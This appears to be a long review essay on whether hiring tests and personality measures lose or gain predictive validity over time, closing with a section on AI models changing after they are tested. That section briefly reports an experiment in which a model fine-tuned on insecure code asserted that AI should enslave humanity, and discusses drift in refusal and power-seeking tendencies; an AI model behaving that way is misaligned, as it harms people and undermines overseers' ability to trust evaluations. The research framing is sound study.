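Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected mainly to the choice of studies. They pointed out that few were field studies that used a predictor to forecast a work criterion. They considered the correlations between successive performances of limited relevance, and they complained that the inclusion criteria had excluded a large body of data from personnel selection.

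The objection to including the successive performances is sound. Hulin and colleagues had defended their inclusion by arguing that performance on a first trial is much like a job sample taken before hiring. That may be true, but then the 23 sequences are evidence about job samples, not ability tests. Hulin and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, so excluding these sequences does not change the 44 of 54 result.

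The requirement of at least three coefficients also meant that the meta-analysis would have left out an employer that checked its test after one year and again after five, even though such a study provides just the kind of evidence that matters for hiring. Hulin and colleagues needed three points to estimate a trend, but two can still show whether validity rose or fell. They thought selective publication was unlikely to have biased their sample, because few researchers had been looking for trends in validity. But the rule favoured experiments with many trials over workplace studies with occasional follow-ups, which could have biased the sample in a different way.

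The predictive sequences in different studies lasted from 8 minutes to nearly 22 years. Someone who practises an unfamiliar coordination task for an hour may go from beginner to fairly competent, while an experienced bookkeeper may do much the same work for years. An employer therefore cannot use an average across both kinds of sequence to estimate how much validity a test will lose per year.

The corrected average fall of .60 would also be impossible for most hiring tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* found a mean observed validity of .16 across 153 samples with 40,740 people. Correcting this for a rating reliability of .52 raises it to about .22. A fall of .60 would leave a validity of −.38, and employers would do better to hire the lowest scorers. Even the uncorrected fall of .15 would remove nearly all of the observed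 .16. Hulin and colleagues did note that the size of the decline varied with the initial validity, so tests that start with low validity probably decline less.

Deadrick and Madigan's 1990 study, *Dynamic Criteria Revisited*, supplied some of the missing field evidence. Among 509 sewing-machine operators, rank-order stability fell as the interval between performance measurements grew, as Hulin and colleagues would have predicted. Yet the validity of cognitive ability rose, so the changes in rank partly favoured operators with higher ability scores.

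The simplex model allows for this combination, and the study shows that it can occur in a real job. But the study covers only one occupation, so it provides little evidence about how often validity rises.

Much larger samples have since supported the case for stability. In *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) reanalysed data on 10,088 people in 31 military occupations, from the same testing project that the National Research Council had described. Across the jobs, the interaction between enlistment test scores and time in service was close to zero, meaning that the relationship between test scores and job-specific performance changed little with time in service.

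This is better evidence about hiring tests than results from an hour of practice on a laboratory task, and a substantial average decline would probably have shown up in a sample this large. However, like the 1988 study of soldiers, it compares different people and does not show that the correlation stayed constant. The project also concentrated on people in their first term of enlistment, so it cannot rule out a decline in the tenth or twentieth year.

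### Old scores and changed performance

The dispute outlasted the original exchange. In *A Review and Extension of Current Models of Dynamic Criteria*, Steele-Johnson, Osburn and Pieper (2000) still described it as continuing. They proposed that the stability of validity depends on features of the task, the job and the organisation, which would mean that there is no general rate of decline.

In *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, Reeve and Bonaccio (2011) reviewed long-term studies of general mental ability tests in education and employment, along with research on how ability develops in adulthood. They concluded that the tests' validity is reasonably robust over time. They attributed apparent declines mostly to changes in what performance consists of and what it depends on, rather than to the age of the test scores.

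The distinction between outdated scores and a changed job is useful, but it partly changes the question. An employer that tests applicants once wants to know how well the scores predict performance in year five. If the job comes to depend on other things, the scores may predict performance less well even if they remain an accurate measure of ability. The "myth" that Reeve and Bonaccio reject is that ability scores quickly go out of date, and their conclusion is compatible with many of the declines that Hulin and colleagues reported.

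Research on the stability of ability supports the claim that test scores lose validity slowly. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, estimated that the scores of 20-year-olds correlate .76 with their scores five years later, and that this correlation levels off after about five years. If performance depends only on a worker's current ability, and a fresh test would have a validity of .50, then a score from five years earlier would have a validity of at least .38. The actual loss should be smaller than .12, because part of the gap between .76 and 1 is measurement error, which already lowers the validity of the fresh test.

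Reeve and Bonaccio make an exception for decisions about individuals. They think an old score probably becomes less useful for diagnosing a particular person, although they describe the evidence as sparse. Breit et al.'s figures show why a correlation high enough for group predictions may be too low for individual diagnosis. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 20-year-old who scored 115 would be expected to score about 111 five years later, with a typical error of about 10 points either way. Breit et al. found a stability of .76 over this interval, slightly below the .80 they use as the minimum for individual diagnostic decisions.

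Separating the age of a score from the timing of the performance requires several tests and several measures of performance for the same people. Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, had up to four consecutive years of high school students' cognitive test scores, followed by four years of the same students' college grades. They could therefore compare how well older and newer scores predicted the same grades, or how well the same scores predicted earlier and later grades.

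The age of the scores was only modestly related to validity when the timing of the grades was the same. Changes over time in what determined the students' performance had a much stronger effect on the decline in validity. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, because most earlier studies tested people only once, so the scores aged at the same rate as the students or workers gained experience. However, the evidence comes from college grades rather than job performance, and students choose new and often harder courses each year, which few employees do.

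Barrett and his colleagues were right that a general ability score remains informative for years, and that employers can learn little about a hiring test from a decline found in laboratory practice or between successive performances. Their claim that most of the observed declines were artifacts has weaker support. The corrections did not remove the declines, the LSAT lost validity while undergraduate grades did not, and Dahlke and colleagues traced a decline largely to changes in what performance required. Hulin and his colleagues were right that a validity measured early may not hold later, but their evidence does not support a universal decline. The military data suggest that ability tests in ordinary jobs often lose little or no validity over the first few years.

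## Whether people change or the work changes

When a hiring test predicts performance well in the first year and poorly in the fifth, the right response depends on the cause. If the workers' abilities have changed, the employer can test them again. If the job has come to depend on other abilities, repeating the same test won't help, and the employer needs a different one. If the best workers have eased off while the weakest have tried harder, the employer may not need to do anything.

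*Test validity from a temporal perspective* distinguishes four cases, according to whether the predictor and the criterion are each stable or changing. It recommends that researchers who assume stability state how long they expect it to last and give evidence. Personnel psychologists have mostly argued over whether abilities stay the same while performance becomes less related to them, or abilities change and performance changes with them.

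### Three explanations for lost validity

In Fleishman's explanation, the changing-task account, practice changes which abilities a task requires. A new forklift driver has to work out what each lever does, so people who reason well do better at first. After a few months every driver knows the levers, and the remaining differences in performance come mainly from coordination. A reasoning test taken before hiring still measures the driver's reasoning accurately, but reasoning now matters less to performance.

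Alvares and Hulin proposed the changing-person account in the early 1970s. They thought that a task keeps requiring the same abilities, but that people gain different amounts of those abilities as they learn it. Hulin and colleagues define ability as a person's current repertoire of relevant skills and knowledge, rather than a fixed capacity, and this repertoire grows whenever the person masters something complex. On this account, a score from before the job started no longer reflects the person's current ability.

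Lloyd Humphreys suggested a third, social explanation. People in a working group know roughly how well the others perform. Those well below the average try harder, and those well above it may ease off, so everyone moves towards the average.

If the performance gaps between workers all shrink by the same proportion, the correlation between test scores and performance stays the same. Validity falls only if new differences unrelated to the test replace the old ones. For example, if the old differences halve and a year of good and bad luck restores the original spread, validity drops from .40 to .20.

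Hulin and colleagues point out that, under the social account, a test's validity can decay without reducing the benefit of hiring high scorers. Suppose a company hires only high scorers, who produce 10 percent more on average than typical applicants would have. If they all drift towards their own group's average, the test's validity among them could fall to zero while the company keeps the full 10 percent. Under the other two accounts, the benefit shrinks along with the validity.

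### Tests given after practice

The changing-task and changing-person accounts can produce exactly the same decline for a test taken once, before practice. If the test predicts performance only because it measures an ability, its validity at time *t* is a product of two correlations:

$$v(t) = w(t)\,\rho(t)$$

Here *w*(*t*) is the correlation between performance and people's current ability, and *ρ*(*t*) is the correlation between the old test score and current ability. *w* falls in the changing-task account, and *ρ* falls in the changing-person account. A validity of .60 drops to .30 if either halves.

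Giving people the same test again after practice can separate changes in people from changes in the task. The next table uses invented numbers and ignores measurement error. Its last row combines a smaller change in the task (*w* falls from .60 to .45) with a smaller change in people (*ρ* falls to .67).

| Account | Early test, first trial | Early test, last trial | Late test, first trial | Late test, last trial |
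|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing task | .60 | .30 | .60 | .30 |
| Changing person | .60 | .30 | .30 | .60 |
| Social | .60 | .30 | .60 | .30 |
| Task and person both change | .60 | .30 | .40 | .45 |

If only people change, the late test should predict the last trial as well as the early test predicted the first, and its correlations should rise from the first trial to the last, mirroring the early test's decline. If only the task changes, the late test should predict no better than the early one. The social account implies the same correlations as the changing-task account, because neither the workers' abilities nor the test has changed. To distinguish these two accounts, a researcher could look for another ability that predicts late performance, or have each worker perform alone with a strong incentive to do well.

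Dunham ran this test in 1974 with a tracking task, in which people try to follow a moving target. The late ability tests predicted the final trial better than the early ones did, which supports the changing-person account, but not as well as the early tests had predicted the first trial. Dunham concluded that changing abilities explained part of the decline and that there was no evidence for changing task requirements. Alvares and Hulin had obtained similar results in 1973.

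Dunham's conclusion about the task seems too strong. The results have the same order as the last row of the table, where both kinds of change occur. Changing abilities explained only part of the decline, and a change in what the task required is an obvious candidate for the rest.

The evidence that people change has another possible explanation. The late tests were closer in time to the final trial, so anything temporary, such as tiredness or boredom, could have affected both and raised the correlation between them. The experiment also lasted only an hour or two. People might well become better in that time at tracking and at tests that resemble it, but their general reasoning is unlikely to have changed much. This account of the experiment comes from Hulin and colleagues, and Hulin had proposed the changing-person explanation himself.

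Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If ability includes every relevant skill, anyone who learns a task has gained ability by definition, and the changing-person account can hardly be wrong. Someone who reserves the word for broad capacities such as reasoning would say instead that the task's demands have changed. Hulin and colleagues acknowledge that such definitions determine many of the conclusions people draw from the data. An employer can avoid the question by asking whether retesting workers on the original hiring test would improve the test's predictions.

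The social account cannot be the general explanation, because validity also falls in laboratory experiments where participants hardly interact. It is more plausible for pilot trainees, law students and employees, who compare themselves with one another every day. But it does not easily explain the law school results, in which the admission test lost validity and undergraduate grades did not. If strong students had relaxed and weak ones had caught up, both predictors should have lost validity. A shift in what law school requires, towards the steady work that undergraduate grades partly reflect, would explain the results better, although nobody has shown that this happened.

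### Ackerman's three phases

Fleishman and his colleagues claimed that broad cognitive abilities matter most at the start of practice, that perceptual and motor abilities matter more later, and that a new ability specific to the task eventually appears. Ackerman found partial support for the first two claims in simple tasks and rejected the third. Fleishman had put ability tests and practice trials into one factor analysis, a method that groups measures by how strongly they correlate. In a simplex, late trials correlate more with one another than with anything earlier, and factor analysis can make this pattern look like a separate ability even when none exists.

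Ackerman's own theory connects the change in abilities to the way people learn. He describes three phases:

- In the cognitive phase, the learner is working out what to do. Performance is slow, full of errors and demands close attention, so it depends mainly on general ability.
- In the associative phase, the learner knows what to do and is strengthening the link between each situation and the right response. Perceptual speed matters most.
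- In the autonomous phase, performance is fast, accurate and possible while attending to something else. The remaining differences between people are mainly psychomotor, such as how quickly they can move their hands.

Someone learning to type first hunts for each letter, then finds the keys faster and faster, and finally types without thinking about them. A test of general ability should predict typing speed best in the first weeks. Ackerman describes the transition as continuous, so the test's validity should decline gradually rather than in two sudden drops.

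How far a learner gets through the phases depends on whether the task is *consistent*. According to Hambrick (1998), who summarised a later paper by Ackerman, a task is consistent when the right response to each stimulus is completely certain once the learner knows the rules. Typing is consistent because the letter *a* is always on the same key. In air traffic control, which Ackerman simulated in several experiments, entering a given command could also be consistent, but deciding which plane should land first depends on a changing situation. Inconsistent work still requires attention after practice, so Ackerman expects general ability to keep predicting performance in it. He found that performance correlated more highly with general ability in less consistent tasks.

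Consistency also affects how much people differ. Ackerman found that the spread in response times shrinks with practice, which is typical of mostly consistent tasks. In other tasks, the spread stays the same or grows. In a consistent task, the benefit of selecting for general ability can therefore shrink both because validity falls and because workers differ less in performance. Suppose that validity falls from .50 to .30 and the spread in performance shrinks by 34 percent, the average in Ackerman's review. The expected advantage of a worker who scored one standard deviation higher falls from .50 to about .20 of the original standard deviation in performance, a loss of 60 percent. An employer looking only at the validity coefficient would put the loss at 40 percent.

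The theory is narrower than its use in personnel psychology might suggest. Ackerman developed it for skills in which movement is important, such as operating simple machinery, parts of driving and the technical side of playing an instrument. He explicitly excluded chess, physics problems and reasoning by analogy. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to assembly work but a much less certain guide to accountancy or management, where the work is mostly thinking.

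Practice can also change what purely mental tasks measure. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports correlations between people's performance on cognitive tasks and their scores on a separate intelligence test, before and after practice. The correlation between the perceptual speed tasks and the test's perceptual speed score fell from .58 to .28. Correlations between the working memory tasks and reasoning ranged from .82 to .96 before practice and from .50 to .68 afterwards, but the fall was statistically significant only in the two conditions with slower presentation. No correlation changed significantly for the episodic memory tasks.

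The researchers removed measurement error when estimating these correlations between underlying abilities, so noisier scores are unlikely to explain the falls. The falls are what we would expect from a changing-task account, but the memory results show that practice doesn't always have this effect. Perceptual speed became less important in the perceptual speed tasks, and its correlations with the two kinds of memory task did not change significantly. The results therefore don't show the rise in its importance that Ackerman expects in his second phase, though he developed his theory for motor skills rather than for tasks like these.

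Hulin and colleagues doubted that psychologists would find many abilities that predict late performance better than early performance. Researchers had already tried a wide variety of predictors, and almost all seemed to be "early" abilities. If a late ability exists, its weight in an equation that predicts performance at successive stages should rise as the weight of the early abilities falls. Hulin and colleagues considered Ackerman's theory a promising way to look for one.

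### Transition and maintenance stages

In *Is the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Job Performance Stable Over Time?* (1989), Murphy applied a similar idea to jobs. He was responding to Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, whose 1986 model treated cognitive ability as the most important cause of job performance and its effect as constant over time. Murphy distinguished *transition stages*, in which workers are learning new tasks or doing unfamiliar things, from *maintenance stages*, in which they do work they have already learned well. He argued that cognitive ability is critical in transition stages but less important in maintenance stages. Researchers later applied the same distinction to personality measures.

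A transition can happen at any point in a career, unlike a beginner's progress through Ackerman's phases. A bookkeeper with ten years' experience enters one when the firm replaces its accounting software. Validity would then depend more on how recently people's work changed than on how long they have worked.

Suppose a test has a validity of .45 for workers in transition and .20 for workers in maintenance. At a firm where the work never changes, validity will fall from .45 to .20 as new recruits learn the job. At another firm, reorganisations keep 40 percent of the experienced staff in transition at any time. If the transition and maintenance groups have the same average performance and spread, validity among the experienced staff will be .30 (.40 × .45 + .60 × .20). A researcher who compared the two firms' fifth-year coefficients might think the test worked better at the second firm, when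 the firms differ only in how often people had to learn something new.

This flexibility makes Murphy's model hard to refute, because a fall in validity can be explained by saying that workers have reached the maintenance stage, and stable validity by saying that they are still in transition. To test the model, researchers have to identify each worker's stage without looking at the validities, for instance from records of promotions and new equipment.

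Two of the field results fit these theories poorly. The 509 sewing-machine operators did repetitive manual work. Ackerman and Murphy would both expect cognitive ability to matter less with practice in such work, yet its validity rose. In the large military dataset, test scores predicted performance about equally well throughout the first few years of service. Frequent changes of garment for the operators, or regular new duties for the soldiers, could explain these results, but there would need to be evidence that such changes took place.

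Still, *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, a contribution to a dispute about general and specific abilities, reports that researchers now generally attribute shifting validities to changes in what determines performance as people learn a task. Coyle, a participant in that dispute, took this as a reason to doubt that general ability tests are useful for jobs people keep for a long time. The commentary adds, however, that general ability should continue to predict performance in work too complex or inconsistent to become automatic. A large share of well-paid jobs probably fit that description, so Coyle's doubt applies mainly to routine work.

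### Comparing new and experienced workers

Workplace tests of these theories often compare different people instead of following the same people over time. In 2001, Farrell and McDaniel tested Ackerman's model with data on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests developed for the US Employment Service. Their design was cross-sectional, so they compared correlations across groups of workers with different amounts of experience.

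Such designs let researchers study many occupations without waiting years for results, but they share the weakness of the army studies, because the experienced group contains only people who stayed. *Ability and Nonability Predictors of Real-World Skill Acquisition* explains that those people tend to have performed well, wanted to continue and had personalities that suited the job.

Selective departure could even produce what looks like Ackerman's sequence. Suppose that general ability and coordination each have a validity of .40 at every stage, and that people who struggle with the reasoning part of the job leave while clumsy people stay. If this reduces the spread of general ability among the experienced workers to 70 percent of its original size, the validity of general ability in that group will be about .29, while the validity of coordination will hardly change. The job would seem to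 depend less on general ability than before, although neither the work nor any individual worker had changed.

### Separating old scores from later performance

Following the same people avoids that problem, but if they take only one test, their scores are older each time the criterion is measured. Dahlke and colleagues could separate the age of the scores from the timing of the grades because they paired each year of students' high school tests with each year of their college grades, which gives up to sixteen validity coefficients. The next table illustrates this design with invented values, not the study's results.

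| | College year 1 grades | College year 2 grades | College year 3 grades | College year 4 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school year 1 test | .47 | .42 | .37 | .32 |
| High school year 2 test | .48 | .43 | .38 | .33 |
| High school year 3 test | .49 | .44 | .39 | .34 |
| High school year 4 test | .50 | .45 | .40 | .35 |

Within each column, the grades stay the same and the age of the scores changes. In the first column, the newest scores predict first-year college grades with a validity of .50, and scores three years older have a validity of .47, only .03 lower.

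Each row uses the same scores to predict progressively later grades. In the bottom row, validity falls by .15 over three years. About .03 of that drop is due to the scores being three years older by the end of the row, which leaves about .12 for changes in what determines grades.

The time between test and grades is four years in all four cells on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, but validity still falls from .47 to .43, .39 and .35. The age of the scores therefore cannot explain this decline.

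Suppose instead that ageing scores were the only problem and lowered validity by .05 a year. The bottom row would still read .50, .45, .40 and .35, but the first column would read .35, .40, .45 and .50 from top to bottom, and every cell on the diagonal would be .35. An employer that tests applicants only once sees only the bottom row, which is the same in both situations. This is why decades of research with single tests did little to settle the argument about causes.

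The actual results resembled the first situation, with the age of the scores mattering much less than changes in what determined the grades.

Even a crossed design leaves some ambiguity. Students who are tested later are also older, and if tests measure older students more accurately, part of the apparent advantage of newer scores comes from better measurement rather than recency. The true effect of a score's age would then be even smaller. Grades can also change for reasons that have little to do with what students need to do well. Their spread may shrink, or strong students may get lower marks because they choose harder courses. Dahlke and colleagues examined both possibilities.

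A supporter of the changing-person account could make the more serious objection that all the tests came before college, so the columns show only how much scores went out of date over the high school years. The students' abilities might have changed much faster in college, when they took no further tests that could have detected it.

Research on the stability of ability makes this unlikely. In their meta-analysis of 205 longitudinal studies, Breit and colleagues found that rank-order stability is low in preschool children, rises quickly during childhood and stays high from late adolescence to late adulthood. The pattern held after they adjusted for test reliability. College students' relative abilities should therefore change no faster than those of high school students.

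They also describe individual studies that followed people for much longer. In the Scottish Mental Surveys, scores at age 11 correlated .67 with scores 59 years later and .54 with scores 79 years later. In another study, scores at ages 25 and 65 correlated .78. If performance depends only on current ability and a fresh test would have a validity of .50, a score from age 25 would have a validity of at least .39 at 65 (.50 × .78). Forty years of ageing would reduce validity by no more than .11, far less than the median corrected decline that Hulin and colleagues reported from sequences lasting at most 22 years.

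These figures are strong evidence against any version of the changing-person account in which people's rank order on broad abilities changes quickly. They are weaker evidence about narrower skills. General intelligence was the most stable ability in the meta-analysis, and many specific abilities were similarly stable, but the studies did not track people's scores trial by trial as they learned a particular job. Alvares and Hulin could still be right that the skills closest to a task change quickly and unequally as people practise it.

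The college study also does not show what kind of change in the work is responsible. Fleishman and Ackerman wrote about people who practise the same task until it requires different abilities. A third-year chemistry student takes different courses from a first-year student, lives more independently and may have found other things to do besides study. Any of these differences could weaken the relationship between test scores and grades without any skill becoming automatic. The equivalent in a job would be a promotion from selling to managing salespeople, after which even an up-to-date score on a test of selling might predict very little.

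Retesting staff on a broad ability test is therefore unlikely to recover much lost validity. In the invented table, using scores three years more recent to predict fourth-year grades would raise validity only from .35 to about .38. An employer would probably do better to find out what distinguishes good from mediocre performance in the fifth year and measure that as well when hiring.

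## Personality measures whose validity rises with tenure

Personality questionnaires, unlike ability tests, measure how people usually behave, but people who have just started a job rarely behave as they usually do. Most recruits work hard at first, whether or not they normally would. A questionnaire that correctly separates diligent people from lazy ones may therefore predict almost nothing about performance in the first few months and a good deal about performance in the third year.

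Ferguson and Lievens (2017) describe research that supports this view of personality in *Future directions in personality, occupational and medical selection*. Fleeson and colleagues repeatedly asked people about their recent behaviour, such as how hardworking they had been in the last half hour. Even conscientious people had lazy spells, but a person's typical behaviour on one day predicted their typical behaviour on the next, and these averages correlated with scores on a standard personality questionnaire. A questionnaire therefore measures someone's average behaviour but not how much they adapt to circumstances. Ferguson and Lievens conclude that how well a trait predicts performance depends on whether the situation lets people express it.

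### The honeymoon effect

Helmreich, Sawin and Carsrud (1986), in *The honeymoon effect in job performance*, correlated airline reservations agents' performance with their achievement motivation and their orientation towards other people. The correlations were small and nonsignificant over the first three months on the job, but several were significant by six and eight months.

Helmreich (1986), in *A Social Psychologist Encounters the Real World*, attributed the delay to high initial effort. Most people who win a position try their hardest during training and the first weeks of work, which hides the influence of personality. That influence emerges once they have settled into a routine and "the honeymoon has ended".

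His final report to NASA, *Determinants of Individual and Group Performance*, gives different timing, with no correlations at the end of training and significant ones by three months on the job. The discrepancy may only reflect different starting points. If the first measurement covered the first three months, a measurement three months later would fall at month six. In both versions, the correlations were absent at first and appeared within about half a year.

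The agents presumably did much the same work at eight months as at three, so a change in the job is not an obvious explanation. This makes the study the best evidence here for a disposition showing in performance as effort relaxes. But Helmreich inferred from the correlations that effort had relaxed, and differences in how quickly people learn could produce a similar pattern. Some beginners have used a booking system before, and such differences may mask the effect of personality until everyone has learned the system. The next table compares the two explanations using invented numbers.

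| | Performance advantage of a trait score one standard deviation higher | Variance from all other causes | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months, everyone tries hard | .06 | .91 | .06 |
| First months, beginners differ widely in skill | .30 | 2.73 | .18 |
| Settled work, under either explanation | .30 | .91 | .30 |

Validity could rise because effort relaxes or because other differences in performance shrink. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by tracking the raw performance gap between high and low scorers, which grows if effort relaxes but stays the same if the other differences shrink. Significance tests are little help, because in a sample of 100 people a true validity of .18 would be nonsignificant more often than not.

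Helmreich thought the honeymoon effect could explain why psychologists struggled to predict pilots' performance from personality. Research since the Second World War had found little relationship between the two, and a Navy review in the 1970s found no personality factor related to dropping out of training. Helmreich blamed the choice of criterion, because almost all of these studies had measured performance in training. When he used ratings of airline pilots on regular flights, personality predicted performance.

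The pilots' results don't separate two possible explanations, however. Helmreich's ratings came from regular flights, after the honeymoon, but they also covered how well pilots managed the crew, whereas earlier research had concentrated on technical flying. The two kinds of rating correlated only about .40, and a hard-driving attitude to work, which Helmreich calls "driveness", correlated with crew management but not with technical skill. Personality might have predicted the new ratings better even in the first week.

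### Seven years of medical school

Lievens, Ones and Dilchert (2009), in *Personality scale validities increase throughout medical school*, reported a larger and longer rise. They followed Belgium's entire 1997 intake of medical students for seven years and used a personality test taken at the start of the course to predict grades. The validity of conscientiousness (the tendency to be organised, dependable and hardworking) rose from .18 in year 1 (627 students) to .45 in year 7 (306 students).

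Validity also rose for openness to experience (curiosity and imagination) and for extraversion. According to Medical Xpress' *Personality predicts success in medical school, says new study* (2009), extraversion was a disadvantage in the early years, but extraverted students got high grades later. Neuroticism had almost no validity in any year.

More than half of the students had left by year 7, and MinnPost (2009) reports that most dropped out because of poor grades. HealthDay's *Personality Traits May Predict Medical School Success* says that those who left, early or late, tended to be less conscientious. The resulting range restriction should have lowered the trait's validity, so attrition is more likely to have hidden part of the rise than to have caused it.

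A more serious concern is that a large statistical correction in year 7 could make a flat validity appear to rise. Lievens and colleagues report *operational* validities, which usually means coefficients corrected for range restriction and an unreliable criterion. Range correction may have enlarged the rise, but it cannot explain all of it. For the standard range correction alone to turn .18 into .45, the spread of conscientiousness among the remaining students would have to be only 36 percent of the original. Even if every student who left had been less conscientious than every student who stayed, the spread would still be about 60 percent of the original, and the uncorrected year 7 validity would be .29.

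Attrition could also have made extraversion look helpful later, because extraverts who survived the early years despite their disadvantage might have been unusually able. This effect is probably tiny. If extraversion and ability are unrelated among entrants, early grades correlate −.10 with extraversion and .50 with ability, and the half with the worst grades leave, then extraversion and ability would correlate only about .03 among the remaining students.

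### Different exams reward different traits

The change in the curriculum is a much stronger rival explanation. In Belgium, early grades came mostly from science courses such as biochemistry and anatomy, while later grades depended increasingly on internships and patient contact. Lievens and colleagues link the growing importance of extraversion and openness to this applied work. Extraverted students were presumably just as outgoing in their first year, when it did little for their grades, so the rise in extraversion's validity seems to come mainly from a change in the criterion.

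Abbiati and Cerutti (2023), in *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, used personality scores from the start of a six-year course in Geneva to predict both parts of the final licensing exam, a multiple-choice test and a practical test of clinical skills. The two parts can therefore be compared without any difference in timing. The table converts the results to standard deviations and shows the approximate difference in exam score for a student one standard deviation higher on each trait, holding gender, aptitude test scores and the other personality traits constant.

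| Trait in year 1 | Written exam, year 6 | Practical exam, year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .14 (significant) | .09 |
| Extraversion | .05 | .14 (significant) |
| Neuroticism | .12 | .25 (significant) |

The personality scores were equally old for both parts, and the students had been at medical school equally long, so neither the age of the scores nor a drop in effort can explain why different traits stood out. The contrast is fairly modest, especially for conscientiousness, but it agrees with research on physiotherapy students. *Do personal and behavioural characteristics of physiotherapy students predict performance during training* found that conscientiousness predicted most kinds of assessment, while extraversion mattered mainly for scores on clinical placements. However, openness predicted lower placement scores at one stage of the physiotherapy course, whereas its validity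 rose in the Belgian medical schools.

The rise for conscientiousness is harder to explain, because careful work should help in both biochemistry and hospital placements. Most students may have put in less effort after the first year, leaving the habitually hardworking with a larger advantage. The benefits of good habits could also have accumulated, since a student who learned anatomy properly in year 1 would find surgery easier to understand in year 5. In the validity recursion, either process would add validity faster than the simplex removes it.

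Ferguson, Semper and colleagues (2014), in *The ‘Dark Side’ and ‘Bright Side’ of Personality*, found the opposite trend among 220 medical students followed through a five-year degree at Nottingham. Conscientiousness had an effect of .16 on pre-clinical knowledge and −.26 on clinical knowledge, with no significant effect on clinical skills. The −.26 holds earlier learning constant. Conscientiousness also had an indirect effect of .13 on clinical knowledge through earlier learning, which supports the idea that good habits accumulate, but the total effect was still −.14.

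Ferguson and colleagues argue that the clinical years require flexibility and that very conscientious people can be rigid. The Nottingham students were more conscientious than a comparison group of students in other subjects, and their scores varied only 60 percent as much. But if too much conscientiousness were the problem, moderate scorers should have done better than those at either extreme, and the researchers found no such pattern. The clinical knowledge exams also used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, similar to the Swiss written exam, on which conscientiousness helped.

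These are partial effects rather than validity coefficients, so they cannot be compared directly with the Belgian figures. They are still a good reason not to treat the rise from .18 to .45 as typical. Abbiati and Cerutti described personality's predictive validity in Geneva as similar over the full course to that over the first three years.

The Geneva results also make it unlikely that the traits became more fixed after the first test. Students' scores in year 1 correlated with their scores in year 6 at an average of only .56 across the five traits. Where the validity of an old score rises, it rises even though people's personalities have partly changed since the test.

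### Advantages that grow on the job

Validity can also change because people improve at different rates. In *The big five personality traits and individual job performance growth trajectories*, Thoresen, Bradley and colleagues (2004) examined two samples of pharmaceutical sales representatives, one in Murphy's maintenance stage and the other in the transitional stage. In the maintenance sample, conscientious and extraverted representatives had higher total sales, but only conscientiousness predicted growth in sales. In the transitional sample, agreeableness and openness predicted both overall performance and its trend. The results held after the researchers controlled for time in the job.

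Validity does not necessarily rise when high scorers' sales advantage grows, because the spread in sales may grow too. If both grow by half, validity stays the same.

The growth in the maintenance sample seems more likely to come from an advantage that builds on itself, perhaps because conscientious representatives follow up with more doctors and gradually gain more regular customers. The honeymoon effect explains it less well, since those representatives should already have settled into their work. The transitional sample also suggests that some dispositions show in performance even when the work is unfamiliar. Almost anyone can put in extra hours for a few months, but becoming curious or agreeable on demand may be harder. Since the samples contained different people, though, other differences between them could explain why different traits mattered.

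Minbashian, Earl and Bright (2013), in *Openness to experience as a predictor of job performance trajectories*, followed 129 newly employed professionals for four years. The typical person's performance improved quickly at first, then more slowly, peaked after 2.93 years and then declined. Openness was not significantly related to initial performance or to the initial rate of improvement, but more open people's improvement slowed less sharply and their decline began later.

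Their finding fits a simple curve in which performance after *t* years is

$$P(t) = P(0) + b\,t - c\,t^2$$

Here *b* is the initial rate of improvement and *c* measures how quickly improvement slows. If two people differ only in *c*, the gap between them grows with the square of time. For example, suppose *b* is .60 for both, and *c* is .102 for a typical person and .092 for a more open one. The typical person peaks at about 2.9 years and the more open person at about 3.3. The gap is .01 after one year, which no realistic study would detect, and .16 after four.

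Minbashian and colleagues' results could reflect a disposition to keep learning after others have stopped. They could equally reflect a changed criterion, because professionals often take on different work in their third or fourth year, and openness might help with the new duties. The exact shape of the curve is also uncertain because the sample included only 129 people.

An employer that checked a measure of openness after the first year would probably have dropped it. Lievens and colleagues warn that early criteria may underestimate the value of personality measures. In their data, a student one standard deviation more conscientious than another could expect grades .18 of a standard deviation higher in the first year and .45 higher in the seventh. Early criteria can also overstate a measure's value. In Nottingham, a first-year check would have made conscientiousness look useful, although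 its total effect on later clinical knowledge was negative.

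## Changes in the AI model after it is tested

The provider of an AI model can change its habits almost overnight, faster than a company could change an employee's, and the model may keep its old name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses *disposition drift* to mean any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests or pass up chances to gain influence. If a model drifts after it is tested, a score that was accurate at the time can become a poor forecast of its later behavior.

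Several kinds of change can happen under one name:

- The provider can train the model further and serve new *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.
- A business can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as customer service records. This can have side effects. Kaplan describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to assert, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.
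- The provider can change the serving software, which routes each request, screens it for safety and selects each word of the reply. The weights stay the same.
- The provider or the user can lengthen, shorten or switch off the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.
- The provider can replace the model with a successor. A name ending in "latest" may refer to a different model next month.

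A company can also run the same model in a different scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it acts) or have it interact with different agents, but this changes the model's circumstances rather than the model.

Many providers offer *pinned snapshots*, dated model versions that they describe as fixed. A pinned snapshot's weights should stay the same, but the software that serves it may still change.

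### Shifts in level and changes in rank

Suppose five models play the cooperation game in March, and a company will use only models that cooperate at least 75 percent of the time. The table shows two ways the models might have changed by June. Cooperation falls by an average of 15 percentage points in both cases.

| Model | March | June: equal shifts | June: unequal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 55 |
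| B | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| E | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Average | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Models that pass | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation with March | | 1.00 | .00 |

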